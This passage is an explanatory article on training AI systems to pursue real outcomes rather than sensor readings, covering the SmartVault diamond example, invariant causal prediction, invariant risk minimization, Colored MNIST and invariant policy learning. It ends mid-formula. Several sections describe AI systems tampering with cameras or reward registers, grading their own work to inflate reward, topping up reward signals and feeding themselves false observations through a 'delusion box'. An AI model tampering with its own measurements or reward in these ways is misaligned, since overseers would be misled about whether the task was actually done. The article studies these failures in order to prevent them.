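# Varying environments and sensors in training so that AI systems pursue outcomes rather than measurements

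## Outcomes, measurements and reward signals

Varying environments and sensors during training is a family of methods for building AI systems that pursue outcomes rather than measurements of them. People who train an AI system usually want an *outcome*, such as a diamond staying in its vault or a program that works. They can feed the training process only a *measurement*, a reading meant to show whether the outcome occurred, such as a camera image, a test result or a human rating. The two agree most of the time. When they don't, a system that has learned to produce good measurements can pass its training and still fail to achieve the outcome. These methods aim to prevent this by deliberately breaking the link between outcome and measurement in many different ways during training, so that only a system pursuing the outcome does well throughout.

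The methods apply to two kinds of machine learning, reinforcement learning and supervised learning. Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto, in the *Introduction* to their textbook on reinforcement learning, describe it as learning what to do in each situation to maximize a number, the reward. The learner tries actions without being told which is right, and the algorithm strengthens those that bring reward. The result is a *policy*, a mapping from what the system perceives to what it does. In supervised learning, a supervisor supplies examples, each of which pairs a description of a situation with a *label* that gives the correct response, often the category to which the situation belongs.

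Designers use reward to tell a learner what they want it to achieve. In their chapter on *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, Sutton and Barto warn that a chess program rewarded for taking pieces may find ways to take them and lose the game. They also assume that the agent cannot change the computation of its reward at will, because that computation defines the task. But they count a robot's sensors as part of the environment, which the agent acts on. The assumption about reward is safe for a chess program but fails for a system whose actions can affect the camera, the grader or the memory that stores the reward. *Tampering* means making a measurement or reward look good by interfering with whatever produces it, instead of achieving the outcome.

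The *reward signal* is the number that the training process receives and reinforces, however it is computed. The *observation channel* is the path from the world to what the system sees when it acts. The *reward channel* is the path from the world to the reward signal or training label, and the same camera can be part of both channels.

### A diamond, a camera and a register

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes an imaginary building called the SmartVault, which uses sensors and actuators to protect a diamond from theft. The AI that operates the actuators predicts what the camera will show after each possible sequence of actions. A model of human judgment scores the predicted videos, and the system carries out a plan whose video scores well. Many of these plans are too complicated for a person to follow, and one with a perfect video may involve swapping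 the diamond for a fake or interfering with the camera.

For the purposes of training, the vault needs one more part: a register, meaning a cell of computer memory that holds the reward signal. Each night ends with a 1 in the register if things went well and a 0 if they did not. To begin with, a simple program fills it in by checking the camera image. A system that comes out of this training might have any of three goals:

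- the diamond goal: the diamond is in the vault;
- the camera goal: the camera shows a diamond;
- the register goal: the register reads high.

Suppose training covers ten thousand ordinary nights. On some, the system keeps the thieves out, the diamond stays, the image shows it and the register reads 1. On the others, thieves take the diamond, the image shows an empty pedestal and the register reads 0. All three goals are met on exactly the same nights, so reward cannot favour one goal over another, and ten thousand more such nights would not help.

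Christiano and colleagues found the same tie in a component that answers questions about the vault. One version reports what the system has worked out about the diamond, and another reports what a person would conclude from the video. Wherever people judge correctly, the two versions give the same answers and get the same score, and it is not obvious which one training would produce. If people sometimes make mistakes, the version that imitates them scores better.

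A *goal*, here and below, is what a system's behaviour aims at across situations. The word does not imply that the system has desires or that its neural network contains an explicit objective. The definition refers to multiple situations because all three goals lead to the same behaviour on ordinary nights and can be distinguished only on unusual ones. A trained policy may also have no goal in this sense, only habits that work on training nights and fail elsewhere. The camera goal and the register goal are both *proxy goals*, meaning that they lead to nearly the same behaviour as the intended goal in most training situations, but not in others. *Goal misgeneralization* occurs when a system trained with a correct reward still competently pursues a proxy goal in new situations.

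### Four things to vary

The proposal is to add nights on which the goals call for different actions, so that training can select among the goals. An *environment* is one setting of the world and its sensors from which training data come. A *distinguishing environment* is one in which pursuing the proxy goal scores worse on the intended goal.

Suppose the designers freeze the camera feed on an old picture of the diamond one night in ten, and the system can tell because the clock in the corner of the image has stopped. On those nights, a system with the camera goal has no reason to lock the doors, because the feed will show the diamond whatever happens, while a system with the diamond goal still needs to lock them. Suppose also that an unguarded diamond survives half the time and a guarded one always does. If the register follows the diamond itself, a policy with the camera goal earns on average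 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05 less reward per night than a policy with the diamond goal, so training disfavors the camera goal.

This result depends on both the register and the stopped clock. If the register followed the picture, both policies would collect full reward on the frozen nights, and any drawback to locking doors would make training favour the camera goal. The method therefore needs a reward that tracks the outcome in exactly the cases where the measurement fails. This can be a *ground-truth reward*, which a simulator computes from the outcome itself, or a reward based on *trusted data*, cases in which the designers know that measurement and outcome agree or know the outcome independently. The stopped clock lets the system tell a frozen feed from a live one. Without such a clue, the system would have the same reason to guard the diamond under either goal, so the fault would not help training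 distinguish between the goals.

Designers can vary four things, and each bears on different pairs of goals.

| What varies | Example in the vault | Goals it can separate |
|---|---|---|
| Layout of the world | A glass copy stands on the pedestal, or the diamond sits on a shelf out of view | Diamond from camera |
| Observation channel | The camera freezes, blurs or points elsewhere | Diamond from camera |
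| Reward channel | A scale or a guard's inspection fills in the register instead of the camera | Camera from register; diamond from register when the new source errs |
| Range of actions | The system gains an arm that can reach the lens, and later the register's wiring | Diamond from camera, then both from register |

Researchers choose the variations in several ways. *Domain randomization* draws the properties of the training environments at random from a fixed distribution. Adversarial methods search for environments in which the policy has high *regret*, meaning that it earns much less reward than the best policy for that environment would. Some work in statistics takes several environments as given and looks for an *invariant predictor*, a rule that predicts a label optimally in all of them.

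The reward channel is the exception in the table. On a night when dirt covers the lens, a register that takes its number from a scale still reads 1, so the camera goal and the register goal differ. But training reinforces whatever number arrives in the register, so the register goal earns full reward under every arrangement. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, argue that no observation can refute the hypothesis that the reward itself was the goal.

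*Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (Africa and Ting, 2025) shows how closely training can follow the recorded reward. (*Wireheading* is an older name for an agent's tampering with its own reward.) Africa and Ting trained two small language models on three tasks, changing little except the source of the reward. In one condition, the model graded its own answer and that grade was the reward. In another, the model still graded itself, but an outside check determined the reward. In a control condition, the outside check determined the reward and the model gave no grades. On summarization, Llama-3.1-8B reached a reward of about 0.95 when its own grades were the reward, while its accuracy stayed near 0.05. The control model reached about 0.20 on both. The models also overrated their summaries by about 0.55 on average when their grades had no effect, so only part of the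 0.92 gap between reward and accuracy under self-grading comes from using the grades as the reward.

The result follows from simple arithmetic. If some action always sets the reward to its maximum of 1, and honest work averages at most *r* < 1, then tampering is better by at least 1 − *r* in every state, however heavily the agent discounts the future. Writing down a high grade is about the easiest form of tampering, and in most real systems tampering would take more steps. Training can also produce tampering when it is not the best policy. In *Satisfied, Not Solving* (2026), agents trained with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, could top up their own reward signal. They did this instead of the task, although solving the task was optimal at every setting the researchers checked. A modest penalty for topping up led agents to solve the task.

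A small gridworld in *MONA* (2025) illustrates why the range of available actions matters. An agent receives a reward of 1 for pushing a block into a hole, minus 0.01 for every step it takes. A camera monitors the hole and ends the episode when it detects a block going in. There are two blocks, and an agent that first pushes one in front of the camera can collect the reward more than once. If the agent couldn't block the camera, this policy would be impossible, and the environment would provide no evidence about what the agent would do if it could.

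### The pointing finger

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, described an early version of the problem in *Look where I'm pointing, not at my finger* (2016). He imagined teaching an AI to put a strawberry on a pedestal. One person places objects in front of the AI's webcam, and another presses a button whenever a strawberry seems to be there. The label on each example is the end of a causal chain: a farm grows a strawberry, someone carries it to the pedestal, and the second person sees it, classifies it and presses the button. The designers mean the label to refer to the strawberry, but the examples fit the second person's judgment and the button press (the "finger" in the title) just as well.

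A concept about the button press may fit the training labels better than the concept of a strawberry does. Suppose the labeller slips on a banana peel and labels a scarf as a strawberry. No concept of strawberries accounts for that label, but "whatever gets the button pressed" does. A concept about a late link in the chain from object to button covers everything earlier that affects that link, including accidents that a concept about an earlier link would miss. If a learner understands the whole chain, predictive accuracy alone therefore favours the concept about the button.

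Letting the AI run its own experiments makes the problem worse. If it presses the button with no strawberry in sight, the result is positive, which supports the button hypothesis.

The argument applies to a learner that models people and buttons very well and is trained only for accuracy. A weaker learner, or one that prefers simple rules, could well settle on strawberries, because a few slips reduce accuracy only slightly and banana peels are hard to model. Yudkowsky did not think the problem hopeless, and suggested, for example, capping the complexity of the strawberry concept once the system has learned it well enough. The worry is that the better-fitting concept will return as the system becomes more capable.

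*Environmental goals*, an entry in the online encyclopedia Arbital, illustrates this with a toy problem about an apricot on a plate. A camera shows the room, and a person presses a reward button on seeing the apricot. The AI can get the reward without the apricot if it can fool the person with easily made fakes, seize the button, change what the button sends, or take over the incoming signal itself.

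The formal version has four ingredients at each time step *t*:

- hidden variables *E*₁, …, *E*ₙ that describe the environment, with *E*₁ standing for "there is an apricot on the plate";
- a rich observation *S*, a complicated function of the hidden variables, in the role of the camera;
- the agent's action *A*, which affects the environment at the next step;
- the reward *R*, which depends on the environment and the action.

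At first, the designers clip the agent's actions to a narrow range, for instance by keeping every component between 0 and 0.5. Within that range, only *E*₁ to *E*ₘ change, the remaining variables stay at zero, and *R* equals *E*₁. The designers then widen the range, and some nonzero values of the remaining variables now yield reward without an apricot, more easily than apricots do. The entry predicts, without testing it, that an agent trained with current methods would produce apricots in the narrow phase and switch to the easier source of reward afterwards.

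A solution must behave "as if" it wants *E*₁ to be 1, and it must use its wider range of actions to get apricots more effectively, which rules out switching learning off. No part of the image *S* may be unbreakably tied to *E*₁, because an agent that only optimized that part would then appear to succeed. One approach in the entry is a temporary signal that flags fraudulent rewards during the early widenings.

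### The sandwich and the delusion box

Yudkowsky also co-wrote the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's 2016 research agenda, *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, with Taylor and other colleagues. It distinguishes sensory goals from environmental ones with the example of a system trained to get a sandwich into a room. The training data might come from objects on a scale in front of a camera, labeled by humans, or from a person in the room who presses a button when food is there. If the system can make an object that weighs as much as a sandwich and looks like one from where the camera and the person are, the data do not distinguish making this object from delivering a sandwich.

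Taylor and colleagues doubted that the obvious response, building ever more elaborate sensors, would scale to highly capable systems. They wanted a system that would give "fool all sensors at once" a low score even if it found a way to do it. Christiano and colleagues later took a similar view of the vault. They considered many independent sensors a sensible precaution, but one that might fail against sufficiently sophisticated plans. Both judgments concern systems much stronger than those of the time, and neither group tested them. An extra camera may still be quite useful against a weaker system.

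Taylor and colleagues instead proposed scoring states of the world by their distance from a state known to contain a sandwich. To compare states, the system uses compressed descriptions that it learns for predicting future observations. Suppose state A is a room with a real sandwich, while state B has a printed picture in front of the camera, a rock on the scale and a person tricked into pressing the button. The current readings in A and B match, but moving the camera would reveal the paper in B, so descriptions that are good at predicting the results of such actions should differ between the two states. This is close to the reasoning behind varied sensors, since a picture that looks like a sandwich from one angle doesn't from another.

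In state C, moving the camera reveals nothing, because the readings no longer come from the room. The system has unplugged the camera and the scale and connected itself to a *delusion box*, a device that feeds it false observations. The box is programmed to respond to every later action just as the real room in state A would.

The delusion box comes from Ring and Orseau's *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011). It is a function, written by the agent, that takes each observation from the real environment and returns another for the agent to receive. Ring and Orseau considered four idealized agents with unlimited computing power. An agent that maximizes reward uses the box to set its reward to 1 forever. It does so, at the latest, once it assigns a probability above 1/(2 − *r̄*) to the box's existence, where *r̄* is the average reward it expects without the box; for *r̄* = 0.5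 the threshold is two thirds. An agent whose goal is a pattern of observations uses the box to produce that pattern, and one that seeks correct predictions uses it to make its inputs predictable. Only an agent that seeks knowledge of its environment has reason to avoid constant use, because the box hides the environment from it.

Ring and Orseau supported these statements with arguments that, as Bill Hibbard noted in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011), fall short of complete proofs. The first three agents are also designed to value their observations, so the delusion box does not show whether training would give a system such a goal.

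Taylor and colleagues thought a remedy that takes the past into account might still work for state C. Just before entering the box, the system can still turn back and see that the table is empty, so its description of that moment should be far from its description of a room with a sandwich. If descriptions are allowed to change only slowly over time, the description of state C has to stay close to the earlier one, and therefore far from the description of state A. They proposed this as a direction for research and had not yet formalized or tested it.

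## Invariant prediction across environments

Statisticians have studied a simpler version of the problem, in which the only task is to predict. Suppose the designers record data from a few thousand nights at the vault. For each night they know the outcome *Y*, which is whether the diamond was there at dawn, and other variables such as the state of the locks, the number of thieves and the camera image. The locks and the thieves are causes of the outcome, and the image is an effect of it. In data from a single environment, all of these variables predict *Y*, and the image probably predicts it best.

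If dirt covers the lens on some nights, the image becomes a worse guide to the diamond, but a locked door works as well as before. *Causal inference using invariant prediction* (Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen, 2015) builds a method on this difference. Given all its direct causes, a variable's distribution stays the same when somebody interferes with any other variable in the system, because the mechanism that produces it is unchanged. The relation between a variable and its effects can change under such interference. A relation that holds in every environment may therefore be causal, but a non-causal relation can also hold if no environment happens to disturb it.

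The method, *invariant causal prediction*, runs a statistical test on every subset of the variables to check whether *Y* depends on that subset in the same way in all environments. In a linear model, this means that the regression coefficients and the distribution of errors are the same in every environment. The method discards the subsets that fail and reports only the variables that all the remaining subsets share.

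If the test wrongly rejects an invariant subset with probability at most *α*, the set of true direct causes passes with probability at least 1 − *α*. Whenever it passes, every reported variable belongs to it. With *α* = 0.05, the method therefore reports a false cause at most one time in twenty, however similar or different the environments are. The basic version assumes that no environment interferes with *Y* itself and that no hidden variable affects both *Y* and its predictors.

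The method often identifies no causes. With a single environment there is nothing to compare, so the empty subset passes and the method returns an empty list. For linear models with Gaussian noise, Peters and colleagues proved that one suitable intervention on each variable other than *Y* is enough to identify all the direct causes. Intervening on an effect of *Y* only shows that the effect isn't a cause. The search also takes a lot of computation, since 20 variables have more than a million subsets.

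*What Environment Invariance Identifies* (Patel, 2026) shows that, with unlimited data, a subset passes exactly when it contains every direct cause of *Y* and none of its direct or indirect effects. Subsets that also include irrelevant variables still pass, so the method keeps only the variables that all passing subsets share. The result requires environments that shift the causes, or subsets that omit a cause will also pass. The environments must also disturb the links from *Y* to its effects, or subsets containing those effects will pass. A camera that works identically in every environment can therefore pass as a stable predictor, which is the statistical reason for damaging sensors on purpose.

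With limited data, the test for invariance can be unreliable. In Patel's simulations, two natural ways of testing rejected truly invariant subsets 49% and 100% of the time, instead of the intended 5%.

### A sensor in numbers

Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, carried the idea over to neural networks. Their first example has three variables, and all the noise terms are Gaussian with mean zero:

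- *X*₁ = noise with variance σ²
- *Y* = *X*₁ + noise with variance σ²
- *X*₂ = *Y* + noise with variance 1

Here *X*₁ causes *Y*, and *Y* causes *X*₂. *Y* can stand for the amount of gold in a storeroom, measured from its average, *X*₁ for the amount delivered, and *X*₂ for the reading of a scale. σ² is 10 in one training environment and 20 in the other, and the scale's own error has variance 1 in both. Least-squares regression gives the following weights and errors.

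| Inputs to the regression | Weights at σ² = 10 | Weights at σ² = 20 | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cause *X*₁ only | 1 | 1 | 10 and 20 |
| Sensor *X*₂ only | 20/21 ≈ 0.952 | 40/41 ≈ 0.976 | 0.952 and 0.976 |
| Both | 1/11 on the cause, 10/11 on the sensor | 1/21 on the cause, 20/21 on the sensor | 0.909 and 0.952 |

Only the regression on the cause keeps the same weight. The weights in the other regressions change because the best weight for a sensor depends on the size of its error relative to the uncertainty that would remain without it. At σ² = 20, the delivery records leave more variation unexplained, so the regression gives the scale more weight.

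Pooling the two environments in equal parts does not help, because it is equivalent to setting σ² to 15, which puts 15/16 of the weight on the scale. If the scale later jams at a reading of 1,000,000, the pooled rule predicts about 937,500, while the invariant rule, which uses only deliveries, is unaffected. But the invariant rule's error in the first training environment is eleven times that of the joint regression, as the table shows, so anyone who knew that the scale would keep working should use the scale.

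We could tell that the scale was not a cause here only because the noise in *Y* changed. If that noise had stayed at variance 10 and only the variance of the deliveries had changed, the joint regression would have put a weight of 10/11 on the scale in every environment, and the scale would have looked as stable as a cause. Making the scale less accurate in one environment solves this. If its error variance rises from 1 to 4 there, the best weight on it falls from 10/11 to 10/14, so the weight is no longer the same in every environment.

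Invariant causal prediction cannot handle the original example. The errors of the regression on *X*₁ have variance 10 in one environment and 20 in the other, so the test for equal error distributions rejects the right answer. Arjovsky and colleagues wanted a criterion that compares only the best predictions, not the spread of errors around them, and that works on pixels, where there is no list of meaningful variables to search.

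### Invariant risk minimization

The criterion splits a predictor into a *representation* Φ, which turns the raw input into features, and a *classifier* *w* (the term is also used for regression), which turns the features into a prediction. Let *R*ᵉ(*f*) be the *risk* of a predictor *f* in environment *e*, meaning its average loss there. The representation Φ *elicits an invariant predictor* if the same *w* minimizes the risk *R*ᵉ(*w* ∘ Φ) in every environment. For squared error and for cross-entropy, the usual loss in classification, this means that the average of *Y* at any given value of the features is the same in all environments.

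*Invariant risk minimization*, or IRM, looks for the most accurate predictor of this kind:

minimize Σₑ *R*ᵉ(*w* ∘ Φ) over Φ and *w*,

subject to: in every training environment *e*, no other classifier *w̄* gives a lower *R*ᵉ(*w̄* ∘ Φ) than *w* does.

In the storeroom example, a representation that keeps both inputs fails the constraint because the best weights differ between environments. One that keeps only *X*₁ satisfies it with *w* = 1 and has a total risk of 30. One that discards both inputs also satisfies it, because the best prediction is then 0 in both environments, but its total risk is 60.

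Each constraint contains an optimization problem of its own, which makes the whole very hard to solve for a neural network. The practical version, IRMv1, replaces the constraints with a penalty:

minimize Σₑ [ *R*ᵉ(Φ) + λ · ‖∇_{*w* | *w* = 1.0} *R*ᵉ(*w* · Φ)‖² ] over Φ.

The symbols have slightly different roles here:

- Φ is now the entire predictor, from raw input to final prediction.
- *w* is a single number that multiplies every prediction. It stays at 1.0 throughout and serves only as a probe.
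- ∇ is the derivative of the risk with respect to *w*, taken at *w* = 1.0. It measures how fast the risk in environment *e* would change if someone scaled all the predictions up or down a little. If no small rescaling would help, it is zero.
- λ sets how much invariance counts against accuracy. At λ = 0 the method is ordinary training on the pooled data.

*w* can be fixed to one number because Φ can absorb any rescaling that *w* would have done. Arjovsky and colleagues proved that a linear predictor with convex losses has the required two-part form exactly when this derivative is zero in every environment.

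The storeroom shows the penalty at work. Take the prediction *aX*₁ + *bX*₂ with squared error. Setting the derivative to zero gives

σ² · [(*a* + *b*)² + *b*² − *a* − 2*b*] + *b*² = 0.

With one environment, many pairs of weights satisfy this, including the joint regression that relies on the scale. A second environment with a different σ² adds a second equation, and both can hold only if the bracket and *b*² are zero. Then *b* = 0 and *a* is either 0 or 1. Of these, *a* = 1 has the lower risk, so two environments are enough to remove the sensor from the predictor.

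The pooled rule has a coefficient of 15/16 on the scale. Shrinking its predictions would lower its risk at σ² = 10, and stretching them would lower its risk at σ² = 20. The resulting penalty totals about 0.69. The pooled rule's total risk is 1.9, compared with 30 for the invariant rule, so IRMv1 scores the invariant rule better only if λ is above roughly 41. Arjovsky and colleagues published the method with a short program for a similar example, which in effect sets λ to 100,000. The method has several practical weaknesses, including the difficulty of choosing λ without already knowing the answer.

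A more natural penalty, the distance between *w* and the best classifier in each environment, fails because training by small steps can't find the point where Φ drops the sensor reading. The penalty jumps at exactly that point, because if Φ multiplies the reading by a tiny number instead of dropping it, the best classifier multiplies it by a huge number to compensate.

### Colored MNIST

Arjovsky and colleagues turned MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, into a test in which colour acts as an unreliable sensor. They gave each image a preliminary label, 0 for the digits 0 to 4 and 1 for the digits 5 to 9, then flipped 25% of the labels at random. A rule that identifies every digit correctly therefore predicts the final label only 75% of the time. Finally, they coloured each image red or green to match its final label, but made the colour wrong with probability 0.2 in the first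 training environment, 0.1 in the second and 0.9 in the test environment.

Colour is therefore the better clue in training, where predicting from colour alone is right 80% of the time in one environment and 90% in the other. In the test, it is right only 10% of the time. The researchers trained small neural networks ten times with each method and reported the average accuracy.

| Model | Training environments | Test environment |
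|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| IRM | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| Ordinary training on grey images | 73.5% | 73.0% |
| Best possible without colour | 75% | 75% |

Ordinary training uses colour along with some information from the digit, and it does far worse than chance in the test. Compared with ordinary training, IRM is about 17 points less accurate in training and about 50 points more accurate in the test. Colour was misleading 10% of the time in one training environment and 20% in the other, and that difference was enough to make IRM rely mostly on shape. IRM still used colour to some extent, and its test accuracy was 6 points below that of the model trained without colour.

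The task favours the method in some ways. It has a single spurious feature, and the two training environments differ in exactly that feature. The 25% label noise also matters, because with clean labels the digit would predict the label almost perfectly and ordinary training would gain much less from using colour. In the vault, the equivalent of label noise is an outcome that the system can't fully predict from its own actions, so that the camera adds information.

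Arjovsky and colleagues also ran a larger version of the storeroom example, with ten-dimensional inputs and three environments. Some variants had hidden common causes, and in some the learner saw only mixtures of the causes and effects. IRM recovered the causal weights better than ordinary training in all eight variants, usually by orders of magnitude. Invariant causal prediction, which is cautious by design, rejected most of the inputs, including true causes.

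### Which changes the theory allows

Invariance across the training environments is useful only if it carries over to new ones, and that depends on what the new ones may change. Arjovsky and colleagues describe the data by a set of equations, one for each variable, and treat each environment as the result of replacing some of them. A replacement is valid under three conditions:

1. The variables still don't cause each other in a circle.
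2. The average of *Y*, given its direct causes, stays the same.
3. The variance of *Y* around that average stays within a finite range.

The equation that produces the label must stay fixed, except for the amount of noise in it. Everything else may change without limit, including a scale that jams at a million. Invariant causal prediction also requires the noise to keep the same distribution.

For the vault, the designers can smear the lens, repaint the walls, send more thieves or put a glass copy of the diamond in the camera's view. They cannot install a weaker lock without recording it among the inputs, because a locked door would then protect the diamond less well than before. They also cannot change how the label is produced. If the label is a camera reading, dirt on the lens changes the label's equation and the theory no longer applies. This problem has larger consequences once the label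 becomes a reward.

The remaining condition concerns diversity. Theorem 9 of Arjovsky and colleagues covers a linear setting in which the learner sees only a mixture of two kinds of hidden variables, much as a pixel mixes information about several objects. The label depends on the first kind, plus independent noise. The second kind can correlate with anything, including that noise. Let *d* be the number of inputs and *r* the rank of the representation, meaning the number of independent directions it keeps. If a representation elicits an invariant predictor in the training environments, the predictor is invariant in all valid environments, provided that

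- there are more than *d* − *r* + *d*/*r* training environments, and
- they lie in *linear general position*: for every nonzero vector *x*, the vectors E[*X*ᵉ*X*ᵉᵀ]*x* − E[*X*ᵉεᵉ], one per environment, span more than *d* − *r* dimensions.

In the second condition, *X*ᵉ is the input in environment *e* and εᵉ is the noise in the label. The first term describes how the inputs vary together, and the second describes how they vary with the noise. Roughly, the condition requires the environments to differ in enough independent ways. Two random halves of one dataset don't meet it, because their distributions are the same, so the second half adds no new direction.

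With 100 inputs, a representation of rank 1 requires 200 environments and one of rank 50 requires 53. A simulator can supply that many, but a company with data from four hospitals can't. The bound is often far higher than necessary. For the storeroom, with *d* = 2 and *r* = 1, it requires four environments, but two are enough, as they were for Colored MNIST. Arjovsky and colleagues call the theorem pessimistic for this reason. They had no equivalent theorem for nonlinear representations, so the evidence for neural networks comes from experiments.

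When the environments are too alike, invariant causal prediction reports fewer causes, possibly none. IRM still returns a predictor, and its output may give no sign that the predictor relies on a sensor. *Convex Mixed-Integer Programming for Invariant Predictions from Multi-environment Data* (Zhang, Mazumder and Taeb, 2026) lists IRM among the methods that may select noncausal variables in this situation, and adds that IRM does not generally recover the direct causes even in linear problems. Invariant causal prediction is attractive for safety-critical sensors because it can leave the causes undetermined, but so far it needs a list of candidate variables and cannot start from raw images.

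### From predictions to policies

A policy, like a predictor, can come to depend on an unreliable input, and several groups have extended invariance to systems that act. *Invariant Policy Learning* (Saengkyongam, Thams and colleagues, 2021) examined when this is worth doing for one-step decisions in which the reward depends on the action, the system's observations and hidden variables. Environments may differ in how the observed and hidden variables arise, but the equation for the reward stays the same. If nothing relevant is hidden, the expected reward for each observation and action is the same everywhere, so ordinary learning can find the best policy for all environments. With relevant hidden variables, the same observation and action can have different expected rewards in different environments. Saengkyongam and colleagues proved that, in this case and under further assumptions, the best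 invariant policy generalizes to new environments.

The diamond is a hidden variable of this sort when the system has only a camera. If the environments disturb the camera, choosing a stable subset of inputs means dropping the camera. This discards good evidence, because the image is reliable when the clock in its corner is running. A learned representation could instead pass the image on when the clock runs and output "unknown" when the clock has stopped. The average outcome given this feature is the same in all environments as long as the live camera makes no mistakes and the diamond's survival rate on nights with a frozen image is the same across environments. IRM's definition therefore permits a system that learns when to rely on its camera, although the experiments below did not test for this.

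*Invariant Causal Prediction for Block MDPs* (Zhang, Lyle and colleagues, 2020) applies invariant prediction to tasks with many steps. In a block MDP, the underlying states, how they change and the reward are the same in all environments, and only the observations differ. Each observation must also fully identify its state. This can still hold when a room is repainted or a camera is moved, but not when the camera feed is frozen, because the same picture then appears whether or not the diamond is there.

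Under these assumptions, it is enough to keep the variables on which the reward depends and everything that influences those variables over time. Prediction does not require the second group. In the standard task of balancing a pole on a cart, the current reward depends only on the cart's position and the pole's angle, but future rewards also depend on how fast both are moving. The algorithm therefore runs invariant causal prediction on the reward, then on each variable it has found, until it finds no new ones. For images, where this search is impossible, Zhang and colleagues trained a neural network to predict the next observation and the reward from its features. They trained a second network to identify the environment from the same features, and trained the first to make that difficult.

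They tested the image version mainly on a simulated running robot called Cheetah. After training on two background colours, this version predicted the robot's motion against new backgrounds better than a model trained on the pooled data. Training with an IRM penalty started from a much higher error, improved slowly and was very hard to tune. In a second test, the network had to imitate an expert's actions when the camera angle changed. Its error on the new angle grew during training, though more slowly than the alternatives' errors did.

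The test closest to an unreliable sensor used the cart and pole. The system received slightly noisy readings of the true state and a noise-free copy, which training would tend to favor. The researchers multiplied the copy by 1 in one training environment, by 2 in the other, and by 3 at test time. The invariant method lost much less performance at test time than pooled training or training with an IRM penalty.

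*Invariant Policy Optimization* (Sonar, Pacelli and Majumdar, 2020) applies IRM's constraint to the policy, with reward in place of loss. The researchers look for a representation on which one policy is optimal in every training environment. They treat this as a game in which each environment has its own policy and the system acts on the average of them all. They update the policies in turn, each to increase the average policy's reward in its own environment. Under mild technical conditions, the points at which no such update can increase the reward correspond to the invariant policies.

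The first experiment was a control problem with 1,000 distracting observations, which mixed the true state differently in each environment. A controller that saw the true state had a cost of 32.1, where lower is better. With two training environments, the ordinary policy had a cost of 97.7 in a new environment, and the invariant method had a cost of 71.3. With ten, the costs were 68.8 and 45.3. Adding a second layer to the ordinary policy gave part of the same gain, lowering its cost to 51.4 with ten environments. With 100 distractors and five environments, the two-layer policy did better than the invariant method, 36.3 to 38.5.

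In the second experiment, a robot in a small gridworld had to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal. With the red and green keys used in training, both methods earned an average reward of 0.94. With grey keys, which were new, ordinary training still did fairly well, earning 0.80, while the invariant method earned 0.85. The standard deviation over ten runs was 0.12 for ordinary training and 0.03 for the invariant method, so the invariant method improved consistency at least as much as average reward.

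In the third task, a simulated robot opened doors. It trained on hinges with friction of 0 and 0.1 and was tested on hinges with friction from 1.1 to 1.5. At every test level, it opened 2 to 4 percentage points more doors with the invariant method than with ordinary training, a small difference given that the standard deviation over five runs reached 13.7 points. The two methods differed more clearly in how the robot used the door handle. After ordinary training, it pushed with the outside of its hook in three of five runs, which works on a loose hinge but is less reliable on a stiff one. With the invariant method, it hooked the handle properly in all five.

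## Where invariance training breaks down

IRM ignored the scale in the storeroom example and relied mostly on shape in Colored MNIST. Each test had only one spurious feature, meaning a feature whose relation to the label changes between environments. With more spurious features, or slightly different numbers, IRM can fail, and the remedy depends on the cause. The training environments may be too few or too similar to reveal which features are spurious. The penalty may fail to rule out a predictor that is not invariant. Or the objective may be sound, but training does not reach its best solution.

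### Too few environments, or too similar

Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, worked out how many environments IRM needs in a simple classification model. The label *y* is 1 or −1, with the same probabilities everywhere, and the hidden features are of two kinds:

- invariant features, which are Gaussian with mean *y* · *m* and variance *s*², the same in every environment;
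- environmental features, which are Gaussian with mean *y* · μₑ and variance σₑ², both of which depend on the environment *e*.

The learner observes a function of all these features that loses no information, and it has unlimited data from each environment. Suppose the function is linear and there are *k* environmental features. Then, apart from degenerate cases, the best invariant predictor solves IRM's problem if there are more than *k* training environments. With *k* or fewer, some predictor that uses environmental features also satisfies the constraint and has lower risk, so IRM selects it instead.

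An example with two sensors shows why. Suppose a camera and a scale in the vault both give positive readings when the diamond seems to be there, with noise of variance 1. In one environment, the camera averages 2 when the diamond is present and −2 when it is gone, while the scale averages 1 and −1. In the other environment, the sensors swap these averages. The best weight on either sensor alone differs between the environments, but the sum of the readings averages 3 or −3 in both, so the same rule for interpreting the sum is optimal in both. A third environment, in which both sensors average 1 and −1, would show that the sum is spurious, because the sum would average only 2 or −2 there and should get less weight. Each environment adds one equation that a combination of readings must satisfy, and ruling out every combination takes more than *k* environments.

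This threshold is slightly lower than the number of environments that Arjovsky and colleagues had shown sufficient. With 100 features, half of them invariant, it is 51 environments instead of 53. The newer result also shows that IRM fails below the threshold, which the earlier theorem left open.

*Iterative Feature Matching* (Chen, Rosenfeld and colleagues, 2021) presents a method that needs far fewer environments but relies on stronger assumptions. The environments must also differ, partly at random, in how the spurious features vary together. Under this assumption, the number of environments the method needs grows only with the logarithm of *k*, while ordinary training and IRM can still fail with *k* or fewer environments. The algorithm works in rounds, each with a fresh group of environments, and in each round it keeps the largest set of feature combinations whose covariance, given the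 label, is the same throughout the group. The guarantee also assumes unlimited data and a known number of invariant features, whose distribution given the label never changes.

More environments help only if they differ in the right way. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence* (2022) illustrates this with Colored MNIST. When colour mostly agreed with the label in every training environment, adding another such environment left accuracy very poor where the relation was reversed. Adding an environment with a reversed relation brought the worst accuracy close to the median. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026), a study of text classifiers, deliberately varied the strength of the spurious correlations across environments.

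For nonlinear predictors, even many environments may not be enough for invariance training to work. Rosenfeld and colleagues constructed a predictor that uses only invariant features on inputs near the training environments, but uses all features on other inputs, as an ordinarily trained predictor would. In the vault, a system like this would ignore the camera in situations that resemble training but rely on it in unfamiliar ones.

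Such a predictor nearly satisfies IRM's objective because the inputs on which it misbehaves are so rare in training. If all the environmental variances are 1, their share is at most

*p* = exp(−*k* · min(ε − 1, (ε − 1)²) / 8),

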